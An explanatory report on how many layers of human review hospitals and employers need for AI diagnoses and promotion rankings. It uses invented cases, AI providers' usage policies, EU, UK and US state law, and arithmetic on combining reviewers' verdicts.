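# Multi-Layer Human Review of High-Impact AI Decisions: Medical Diagnosis and Employee Promotion

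## What multi-layer review is and which errors it should catch

In multi-layer human review, two or more people check an AI system's recommendation about a person, each with a separate task. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a score, a place in a ranking or a proposed decision. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and employers use them to help choose whom to promote. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the system. The operator ("deployer" in EU law) is the hospital or employer that makes decisions with it. A reviewer, or in radiology a reader, is a person who checks a recommendation. Each separate check counts as a layer if the reviewer can change the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly describe human oversight as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to particular people and often divides among several of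 them. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Two invented cases

Ruth is 58 and has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The AI gives it a low score and marks it clear, but a faint distortion of the tissue in her left breast is an early cancer. Ruth moved last year, and the older images that a reader could compare with this one are still at her former hospital.

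Imran handles claims for an insurance company and would make a good team leader. He is one of forty people who have applied for twelve team-leader posts, and an AI system ranks them on claims closed in the past year, managers' ratings and a recorded interview. Imran comes fifteenth, below the cut-off. He spent four months of that year on parental leave, and the system divided his closed claims by twelve months instead of eight.

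### Misses and false alarms

Ruth and Imran are both false negatives: the system passed over someone it should have picked out. A false positive is the opposite mistake, a healthy woman whom the AI flags or a poor manager whom it ranks near the top. Suppose a screening programme runs its AI on 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. With imaginary but convenient figures, the results might look like this:

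| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the mammogram | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| AI marks it clear | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the check clears, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 per cent.

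Because only about 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about one in seven of those the AI flags has it. A reader would have to check about 470 cleared mammograms to find one missed cancer. Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is nearly useless as a guide, because a system that marked every mammogram clear would be right 99 per cent of the time and find no cancers, while the one in the table is right about 95 per cent of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes the same point about bone marrow. Plasma cells, which decide a diagnosis of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, may make up only 1 to 15 per cent of the cells in a sample, so a model can score well by classifying the other cells correctly.

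Using the table also means assuming that someone knows the correct answer. That is roughly fair in medicine, though Gitau notes that experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently without any of them being simply wrong. It is a much bigger assumption in promotion, because no test can show whether Imran would have led a team well. To fill in the table, an employer must first decide what good leadership is and who should judge it.

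In both fields, a wrong assessment affects one person, who may not be able to undo it. A cancer that could have been removed this spring may have spread by the time Ruth feels a lump. Imran loses a year of higher pay, and perhaps later posts that team leaders would normally be considered for. False negatives are also harder to notice than false positives. If the AI wrongly flags a woman, more tests clear her, and a bad team leader soon gets noticed. But a missed cancer goes unnoticed at the time, and nobody observes how well a passed-over employee would have done the job. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about false positives, and may come to think its system is better than it is.

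### The layers, from the data to the audit

An operator can place a check at six points. The first check is on the data that go into the system, such as whether they belong to the right patient, whether the images are complete, and whether the work record covers the months it should. Later reviewers are badly placed to catch these errors because they usually work from the same file. In England, faulty laboratory machines gave wrong diabetes results, and at least 55,000 people needed new blood tests, according to a BBC investigation that Patient Safety Learning summarises. AI was not involved, but a doctor reviewing one of those diagnoses would have seen a high blood-sugar reading and agreed with it. Data can also be missing. *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025), published by the UK government, explains that an error disrupted invitations for people who had registered with a new GP practice,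 where key details were absent or wrong. If a woman never receives her invitation, there is no mammogram for a later reviewer to check.

The fault in Imran's case is of this kind, and it closely resembles one that a California court is now considering. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its choice of whom to lay off. They allege that the selection drew on keystroke monitoring, use of AI tools and algorithmic performance rankings, and that Meta did not correct these for time on protected leave (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). They argue that people on leave cannot accumulate many of those scores at all. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). The judge let the layoffs go ahead but saw "serious questions" (Sellers,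 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*), and may reconsider if more evidence of the AI's role emerges (Free Press Journal, *'Cannot Stop Job Cuts'*).

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed on behalf of a deaf employee at the tax-software company Intuit, alleges that speech-recognition software misheard her accent and wrongly reported that she had strayed from her script. She and her manager discovered the error together, according to the complaint. It also alleges that in 2024 Intuit made her take a video interview on a platform that can transcribe and score answers automatically, then refused her a promotion. A panel that sees only the final score from such a platform cannot tell whether a low score reflects a poor answer or an inaccurate transcript.

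The first reviewer then checks whether the recommendation fits the case. A radiologist may see the distortion that the AI missed. A manager may know that Imran ran his team for a month when its leader fell ill, which isn't in any database. At this stage, people can most easily add information that the system never received. According to Gaube and colleagues, the error has to be detectable, the reviewer has to be able to recognise it, and the available intervention has to work. Review by a tired generalist with ninety seconds per scan may meet none of these conditions.

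An independent second reviewer catches the first reviewer's lapses, including agreement with a wrong AI. In a blinded review, the second reader sees neither the AI's output nor the first reader's conclusion. Without blinding, the second reader may simply repeat the first one's mistake. How much a second opinion adds depends on how often the two reviewers err on the same cases. When two competent readers disagree about a shadow on a mammogram, the operator also learns that the case is borderline, which a single confident verdict would have hidden.

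The disagreement then goes to arbitration, where someone more senior or a panel usually reviews both opinions and the evidence behind them. A fixed rule could settle it instead, but any such rule has a drawback. If one vote is enough to recall a woman for tests, there are more false positives. If recall takes two votes, a reader who spots Ruth's cancer can be overruled by a colleague who missed it. An arbitrator can weigh the readers' reasons, but sees only disputed cases, so Ruth's mammogram won't go to arbitration if the AI and both readers agree that she is clear.

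Notice and appeal bring in the person affected, who often knows facts that no insider would think to look up. Imran would recognise the mistake about his leave in seconds if someone showed him the figures. That requires telling him that an AI system ranked him and on what basis. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, notes that people do not always know that an automated system has assessed them. This layer is weaker for Ruth, because a letter saying that her mammogram is clear gives her nothing to dispute. At most, the letter can usefully tell her which symptoms mean she should return early.

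An appeal also needs somebody to hear it. Employment Cases Update's *Milrine v DHL Services Limited* (2026) describes a British dismissal in which the internal appeal was meant to be a full rehearing. The first appeal manager declined to hear it, and the replacement did not turn up while the employee and his union representative waited on site. The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed the employee's appeal in the later unfair-dismissal case. The case did not involve AI, but an operator that lists "right of appeal" among its safeguards could also fail to provide someone to hear the appeal.

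The last layer is an audit of a sample of finished cases, including cases on which everyone agreed. An auditor can find patterns that no single file contains. One visible sign of the faulty diabetes machines was that type 2 diagnoses in England rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4 per cent more than expected, according to Medical Brief. An auditor might likewise discover that an employer's system ranks people lower after parental leave, or that a diagnostic model does well on average but badly on one rare form of a disease. But based on the figures in the table, a random sample of 500 cleared mammograms would contain only about one missed cancer, so the auditor needs either a very large sample or a good idea of where to look.

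### Before, during and on request

These checks differ in when they act and whom they can help. The data check, the two reviewers and the arbitrator all require a person's approval before anything happens to Ruth or Imran. The EDPS considers review at this stage potentially the most important, because it is the last chance to intervene before an output takes effect.

The supervisor of a running system watches many results together and can change the software, the workflow or the staffing. These changes generally come too late for the patient whose result revealed the problem but in time for the next one. Gaube and colleagues call this supervision systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. They add compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example of an AI that checks head scans for bleeding, radiologists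 or emergency doctors review what the AI flags, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

Review on request starts only when someone objects. It takes little work because most people never ask, but this also makes it a poor substitute for approval when people can't see that they have been harmed. An operator that claims to have "human review" may mean any of these arrangements, which are not interchangeable. The law requires approval for some decisions.

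### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Gitau considers it most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, as can happen in a busy hospital reading room. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested category beside each. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and even experienced readers were affected. The set was small, and readers may behave differently when a real patient is waiting. But the finding is relevant to Ruth, whose reader sees the word "clear" before looking at the image. It also explains why adding reviewers can help less than expected, since seeing the same wrong answer first can bias them all in the same direction.

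Some reviewers see the error but still let it through. The EDPS observes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct. Others have no power to override. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The government returned to teachers' grades within days of the first results. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

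### Two failures on record

In July 2025 Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a healthy Londoner in his twenties who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He did not have diabetes. An AI tool called Annie, which summarises incoming documents for GP practices, had produced a record that gave him type 2 diabetes, a list of medicines and a "likely angina", around the time that he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The record named the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". (Annie handles paperwork and does not read scans, though a false diagnosis in a patient's file can do harm wherever it comes from.)

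The practice did have one layer of human review. A member of staff spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version, and nobody checked it again. The error came to light when a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through the file with the patient, who by luck became the second reviewer. An NHS representative called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. This seems the better explanation, because a person who corrects false summaries all day will sometimes save the wrong version. A second check before filing could have caught the error, since the summary named an invented hospital.

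The personnel case concerns removal from work rather than promotion, and a simple rating algorithm rather than a sophisticated AI, but a tribunal has examined it closely. Umair Ayyub had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra when the company cut off his access in July 2025 because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85 per cent. On 10 April 2026, Australia's Fair Work Commission ruled the removal unfair. According to Human Resources Director's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, only 7.2 per cent of deliveries were rated, and nine of his last 20 negative ratings came with no explanation. The company did not tell him about the threshold until February 2025, and then counted earlier ratings against him.

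After the system issued its notice, a human team in the Philippines or India read Mr Ayyub's reply, but the team could consider only five prescribed matters. These did not cover his explanations, which were Canberra's parking, its traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment blocks. *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that the bench called this "illogical and arbitrary". The bench held that the applicable code calls for weighing considerations in a way that only a human can. It overturned a January ruling in Uber Eats' favour, ordered the company to reactivate him and told the two sides to work out his lost pay.

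## Deciding which decisions need a human reviewer

An operator has to find out whether an AI recommendation needs human review at all before working out how many people should check it. The requirement can come from the operator's contract with the AI company or from law. AI companies require human review for some uses and can cut off customers who ignore this. Some laws require oversight directly, and others give people rights that depend on whether a human took part in the decision. One competent reviewer satisfies nearly all of these rules, so the operator usually decides whether to add more.

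### What AI companies require of their customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more detailed terms than its main competitors, and its *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of policy changes. The medical entry includes diagnosing a condition, and the employment entry includes ranking candidates and "promoting or demoting". A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The operator must tell the individual that AI was involved. Anthropic does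 not set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case.

These terms used to be narrower. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of 2025 described them as requirements for "consumer-facing" uses, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that they applied only to those uses. An employer ranking its own staff could have thought itself exempt. The current version applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so Imran's employer would need a reviewer if it had built its ranking on Claude. Ruth's hospital probably uses a specialised product whose maker sets its own conditions.

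Anthropic does not require human review for work that relates to a high-risk decision but makes no recommendation. A model may explain how a disease generally works, help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given, or draft and summarise for internal use. It may also carry out a decision a person has made, or apply a fixed formula that leaves no room for judgement about the individual.

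Two of these exclusions could let errors through. The false diabetes diagnosis that Nolan reported came from software that summarised documents, and a reviewer who trusts a summary may never open the original. The fixed-formula exclusion would cover part of Imran's case, because his closed claims were divided by twelve months. The ranking based on that figure would still need a reviewer, but nobody would have to check the division.

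The exclusion for favourable decisions lets an operator act without review, where the law allows, on a recommendation that is "wholly favorable to the individual" in four situations: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial or conditional approvals don't qualify. The exclusion doesn't cover promotion or diagnosis. This helps Ruth, because her clear mammogram result looks favourable but is wrong.

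The case for this exclusion is that a wrongful refusal usually hurts a claimant more than a wrongful approval hurts anyone. But it also leaves wrongful approvals undetected. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 10,000 claims, of which 500 are invalid, and approves 95 per cent of the valid claims and 10 per cent of the invalid ones. It approves 9,075 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and refuses 925, 475 of them wrongly. By reviewing only the refusals, the insurer avoids about nine-tenths of the work and can still correct all 475 wrongful refusals. But nobody checks the 50 wrongful approvals, and the people who receive the money have no reason to complain, so the insurer wouldn't know if there were 500 wrongful approvals instead.

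Other policyholders pay for those mistakes, and where a health service has limited places, the mistakes disadvantage whoever is next in the queue. An operator that uses the exclusion should therefore audit some of its approvals. A 5 per cent sample, about 450 claims, would contain two or three of the false ones, so the audit could reveal a tenfold rise in false claims but not a doubling.

OpenAI requires less than Anthropic. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the listed areas include employment and medicine. A copy from November 2025 has "decisions" instead of "actions". The new text also covers transactions and submissions, which matters now that AI agents can send letters and file forms themselves. However, OpenAI doesn't define human review or require that the reviewer be qualified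 or able to change the result. It comes closer to Anthropic on diagnosis, because a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". That requirement doesn't cover promotion decisions, which don't require a licence.

OpenAI also rules out some uses however many people review them. Customers may not infer anyone's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so Imran's employer could not have a model score the enthusiasm in his recorded interview. The conditions for individual accounts are stricter still. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibits using output about a person to make employment, medical or other important decisions about them. A manager who pasted forty staff records into a personal ChatGPT account and asked for the best twelve would break those terms even if a whole panel then checked the answer. (Businesses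 have separate terms, as do individual users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.)

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision", and its examples include employment and healthcare. The word "detrimental" appears to exempt every favourable decision from supervision, including a decision to promote the wrong person. That goes well beyond Anthropic's four situations. "Supervision" is also looser than review, since watching a system's results in bulk might count. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers, last revised in April 2025, requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may affect someone's job opportunities or cause physical harm. Customers who build autonomous systems must also be able to intervene, especially where an action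 is sensitive or irreversible. None of the four companies asks for a second reviewer.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies using two lists. Annex III lists uses, including decisions on promotion, and Annex I lists existing product laws, including the EU's rules for medical devices. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, which is normally the case for software that reads mammograms.

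The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. According to Cooley, a law firm, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a delay of a year. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, which could matter to a public hospital. A provider may also keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, without new obligations, as long as its design does not materially change. Ruth's hospital could therefore use a system for years without Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, ever applying to it.

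Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. An employer might try to comply by having one person monitor promotion rankings in bulk, but that would be hard to call proportionate.

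The Act requires review by two people only for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone by, for example, comparing a face filmed at a distance with a database. Under Article 14(5), the operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates, which only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be.

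Because both people must agree, either can block the match. This reduces false positives but increases missed matches, which is a sensible tradeoff when a wrong match could get an innocent person arrested. It would be a bad rule for mammograms, because a reader who missed a cancer could overrule the one who spotted it.

The two-person rule is also weaker than it looks. "Separately" does not clearly mean blinded, so the second person may already know the first one's answer. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks. The most obvious users of the technology are law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities, and the rule does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

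### Where adding a reviewer removes other protections

Until December 2027, the main EU rule for someone in Imran's position is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The conditions for health data are stricter. To let an AI clear Ruth's mammogram alone, a hospital would generally need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

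Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that token review is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving one of these scores, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe applicants no explanation and the lender might be unable to give one. The ruling was about credit, but if courts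 took the same approach to promotion, a panel that nearly always followed an outside provider's ranking would not avoid Article 22 by signing the result.

The UK now has a similar test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits more automated decisions than EU law does, except where they rely on sensitive information such as health data. A British employer could let an AI system choose its team leaders if the employer told the applicants and gave them a way to object and to have a person step in.

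California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, show the incentive most clearly. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement requires a reviewer to understand the output well enough to use it, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Small businesses are mostly exempt because the rules apply only to companies above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

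An employer with no such reviewer must give its staff advance notice, access to information about how the system reached its output, and generally either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Under these rules, an employer that adds one qualifying reviewer doesn't have to provide any of this. That could leave Imran worse off, because a reviewer might find his low ranking plausible, whereas Imran would be able to spot the missing four months himself if he had access to the inputs.

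Critics raised this problem while the state was drafting the rules, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* includes their comments and the agency's replies. An earlier draft had also covered systems that "substantially facilitate" a decision, and several commenters argued that the narrower wording would let businesses get by with minimal human involvement. Some said employers had already used this strategy to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. One group wanted the definition to require sufficient time and resources for review.

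The agency replied that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules by certifying its own compliance, and that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time and resources on it. This reading is reasonable but will be difficult to enforce, because someone would have to find out how long reviewers spend on each case, and employees who receive no notice have little reason to ask.

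### Colorado and review after a refusal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers an AI system even when a person makes the final decision, if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. People gain the right to a human reviewer after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or materially worse pay. The bill doesn't require anyone to review the decision beforehand.

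Imran's employer would have to explain the decision and the AI system's role in it within thirty days of turning him down. He could then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand what the output was based on, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The right of correction covers facts, such as Imran's recorded months at work, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so he would need the reviewer to reconsider his place in the ranking.

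The statute does not clearly cover promotions. It refers to an employment opportunity that "creates or may create" an employment relationship, which fits job applicants better than current employees, although its definition of a consumer includes employees. The attorney general's draft rules cover promotion, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the rules would also require review to be staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

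This law would do little for Ruth. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that the law largely exempts healthcare organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA and excludes federally regulated medical devices from most requirements. Even without those exemptions, a letter telling her she is healthy does not look like an adverse outcome.

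The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI sued over the statute that this law replaced, and a federal court ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers replacement laws. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended.

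The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, criticises the law in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) because legislators dropped the earlier duties to assess systems and guard against discrimination, and because individuals cannot sue.

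### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who reviews | When | With what power | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in force | A person qualified in the field, with a licence where the law requires one | Before anyone receives or acts on the recommendation | To change it | One |
| OpenAI, in force | Undefined, but a licensed professional for advice that needs a licence | Before the action | Undefined | No number |
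| Google, in force | A human supervisor | Undefined | Undefined | No number |
| Microsoft, in force | "Appropriate" human oversight | Undefined | To intervene, for autonomous systems | No number |
| AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 (promotion) or 2 August 2028 (medical devices) | People assigned to oversee the system | While the system is in use | To disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | No number |
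| AI Act, Article 14(5), from 2 December 2027 | People with competence, training and authority | Before acting on a remote biometric match | To block the match | Two |
| GDPR, Article 22, in force | Someone with authority and competence | Before the decision, or on request if an exception allows automation | To change the decision | One is enough |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, in force | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | Enough to make the involvement meaningful | One is enough |
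| California, from 1 January 2027 | Someone who can interpret the output | Before the decision, or on appeal | To make, change or overturn the decision | One is enough |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027, enforcement suspended | A trained person whom the operator designates | On request, after an adverse outcome | To approve, modify or override the decision | One |

An operator working in several jurisdictions should design its review process for the strictest rule that applies. A single reviewer who is qualified, sees the evidence and can change the result before it takes effect would meet most of these rules. Colorado would still require notice and a chance for reconsideration after the decision. Separate rules divide the duties between provider and operator.

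### Choosing the number of layers

The legal minimum for review is the same for a borderline tumour and a request to change shifts, so operators can't use it to decide how much review a decision needs. The procedure below starts with one reviewer and adds or removes layers.

1. Start with severity. If the worst that a wrong result can do is cause inconvenience, and no rule requires review, audit a sample and use no reviewer. If it can damage someone's health, income or liberty, have at least one person check it before it takes effect.
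2. Ask whether the person affected would notice the error and could get it undone in time. If so, count an appeal as a layer. If not, add a second, independent reviewer before the result takes effect.
3. Consider false negatives and false positives separately. Put the extra reviewer on the results where the worse error hides, and decide in advance whose view prevails when reviewers disagree.
4. Multiply the number of cases by the minutes that a proper check takes. If the staff don't have those hours, give fewer cases a second look and keep the time per case.
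5. Use the AI's measured error rate, taken from the operator's own cases, to estimate how many errors each layer could find. Drop a layer that would find almost none. If nobody has measured the rate, assume that it is high.

If a reviewer checks a group of *N* results, of which a share *e* are wrong, and catches a share *c* of the errors, the reviewer will find *N* × *e* × *c* errors and miss *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). Finding one error takes 1 ÷ (*e* × *c*) checks on average. Here, *e* is the error rate within the group under review, which may be very different from the system's overall error rate.

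For Ruth, the severity is the highest possible, and she cannot notice the error until she has symptoms. An appeal therefore does not count, and the procedure calls for two independent readers. A missed cancer is the worse error, so both readers should look at the mammograms that the AI clears. In the invented screening programme, the AI clears 9,425 mammograms, with 20 cancers among them.

If the first reader catches 60 per cent, that reader finds 12 cancers and misses 8. At a minute per image, the work takes about 157 hours, or 13 hours for each cancer found. Suppose the second reader then finds half of the remaining eight. That makes four more cancers at about 39 hours each, a price that a hospital could reasonably pay. (The 60 per cent and the half are guesses, and the second figure depends heavily on whether the two readers tend to miss the same things.)

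The second reader also creates false positives. Wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the healthy women in this group would affect 188 women for four cancers. That is a good reason to send disagreements to an arbitrator before calling anyone back.

The 575 mammograms that the AI flags need a different rule. Further tests will correct most false positives, so one reader's agreement should be enough to call a woman back. Dismissing a flag is more dangerous because 80 of these women have cancer, so it should require two readers. A hospital without enough staff could limit the second reading of cleared mammograms to those most likely to contain a missed cancer. It should include women like Ruth, whose earlier images are missing, and it should check the data beforehand and audit the results afterwards.

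Imran's case is different. Losing a promotion is serious, but the employer can fully reverse the decision until it fills the posts, and Imran would recognise the mistake if he saw his figures. An appeal is therefore very useful if it happens before the appointments are final. Wrong rejections and wrong selections are also linked. Because there are exactly twelve posts, every good candidate the system wrongly leaves out makes room for someone who would not otherwise have been chosen.

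Reviewing forty applicants for promotion at half an hour each takes one reviewer only twenty hours, so volume is no obstacle. The error rate is hard to measure because no test shows who would have led a team well. But the employer can already measure how many of the forty files contain a factual error by checking them against leave and payroll records.

The employer should therefore check all forty files first and have one manager review every applicant. A second manager should independently assess those near the cut-off, perhaps those ranked seventh to eighteenth, which takes another six hours. The employer should then send every applicant their figures and allow a week for corrections before confirming the twelve appointments. That week would help Imran more than a third manager would, because a third manager would read the same file, with the same twelve months in it.

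## How much a second or third reviewer adds

The plan for Ruth's hospital assumed that a second reader would find half of the cancers the first had missed. Whether that is realistic depends on how often two readers miss the same cancer and how hard each looks when they know someone else is looking too. The gain also depends on the rule the hospital uses to combine their answers.

### Either reviewer, both, or a third opinion

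Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 60 of them have the disease. This example leaves out the AI for now. Each reviewer has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, so a reviewer misses a share *m* = 0.2 of the people who are ill and wrongly flags a share *a* = 0.05 of those who are healthy. One reviewer finds 48 of the 60 and raises 497 false alarms among the 9,940 healthy people.

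We now add a second, equally good reviewer who reads every scan without seeing the first one's answers. We assume that their errors are independent, meaning that if one misses a patient, the other is no more likely than usual to miss that patient.

The hospital could order further tests whenever either reviewer flags someone. It would then miss an ill person only if both reviewers did, which has a probability of *m*², or 0.04. The pair finds 1 − *m*² = 96 per cent of the ill, about 58 people. But a healthy person now avoids further tests only if both reviewers clear them, so the share of healthy people flagged rises to 1 − (1 − *a*)² = 9.75 per cent, or 969 people.

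If the hospital acts only when both reviewers flag someone, the two reviewers find (1 − *m*)² = 64 per cent of cases, about 38 people. False alarms fall sharply to *a*² = 0.25 per cent, about 25 people, because both reviewers have to make the same mistake.

With arbitration, a third reviewer decides the cases on which the first two disagree. An ill person reaches treatment if the first two both flag them, or if only one does and the third agrees. The first two disagree about an ill person with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), so the total probability of treatment is (1 − *m*)² + 2*m*(1 − *m*)² = 89.6 per cent, or about 54 people. For healthy people, the same calculation gives *a*² + 2*a*²(1 − *a*) = 0.725 per cent, or about 72 false alarms.

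| Rule | Ill people found (of 60) | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are ill | Scans read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 48 | 497 | 9% | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 58 | 969 | 6% | 20,000 |
| Both of two | 38 | 25 | 61% | 20,000 |
| Third decides disagreements | 54 | 72 | 43% | about 20,960 |

Reviewers are rarely equally good. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for combining medical tests that differ in accuracy, and these work just as well for human reviewers. If the two sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the either rule finds *s*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*s*₂ of the ill and the both rule finds *s*₁*s*₂.

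Having the reviewers work in sequence gives the same results with less work. Under the both rule, the second reviewer needs to read only the 545 scans that the first one flagged, because a second reading can't change the outcome for the rest. Under the either rule the saving is small, because the 9,455 scans that the first reviewer didn't flag still need a second reading. However, a reviewer who receives only flagged scans knows what the first reviewer thought of them, so the second reading is no longer blind.

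The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Arbitration finds 15 more ill people than the both rule but raises 47 more false alarms, about three for each extra patient. The either rule finds only about four more people than arbitration and raises 897 more false alarms, about 230 for each extra patient. The both rule therefore does the least harm if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the either rule if it is more than about 230 times as bad, and arbitration if it is anywhere in between.

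Suppose the hospital counts one miss as equal to fifty false alarms. A single reviewer then does harm worth 1,097 false alarms, the either rule 1,089 and the both rule 1,105. Arbitration does harm worth 384. (These sums leave out the reviewers' time, and arbitration takes slightly more than twice as much of it as a single reading.)

Böttcher and colleagues favour the both rule, applied in sequence, when a disease is rare, because it needs the fewest tests and most of the people it flags are ill. This seems wrong for a cancer, since the rule would miss 22 of the 60 patients. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, prefer the either rule for bowel cancer because the both rule can never find more cancers than a single test. A hospital can't choose between the rules based on how rare the disease is unless it also decides how serious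 each kind of error is.

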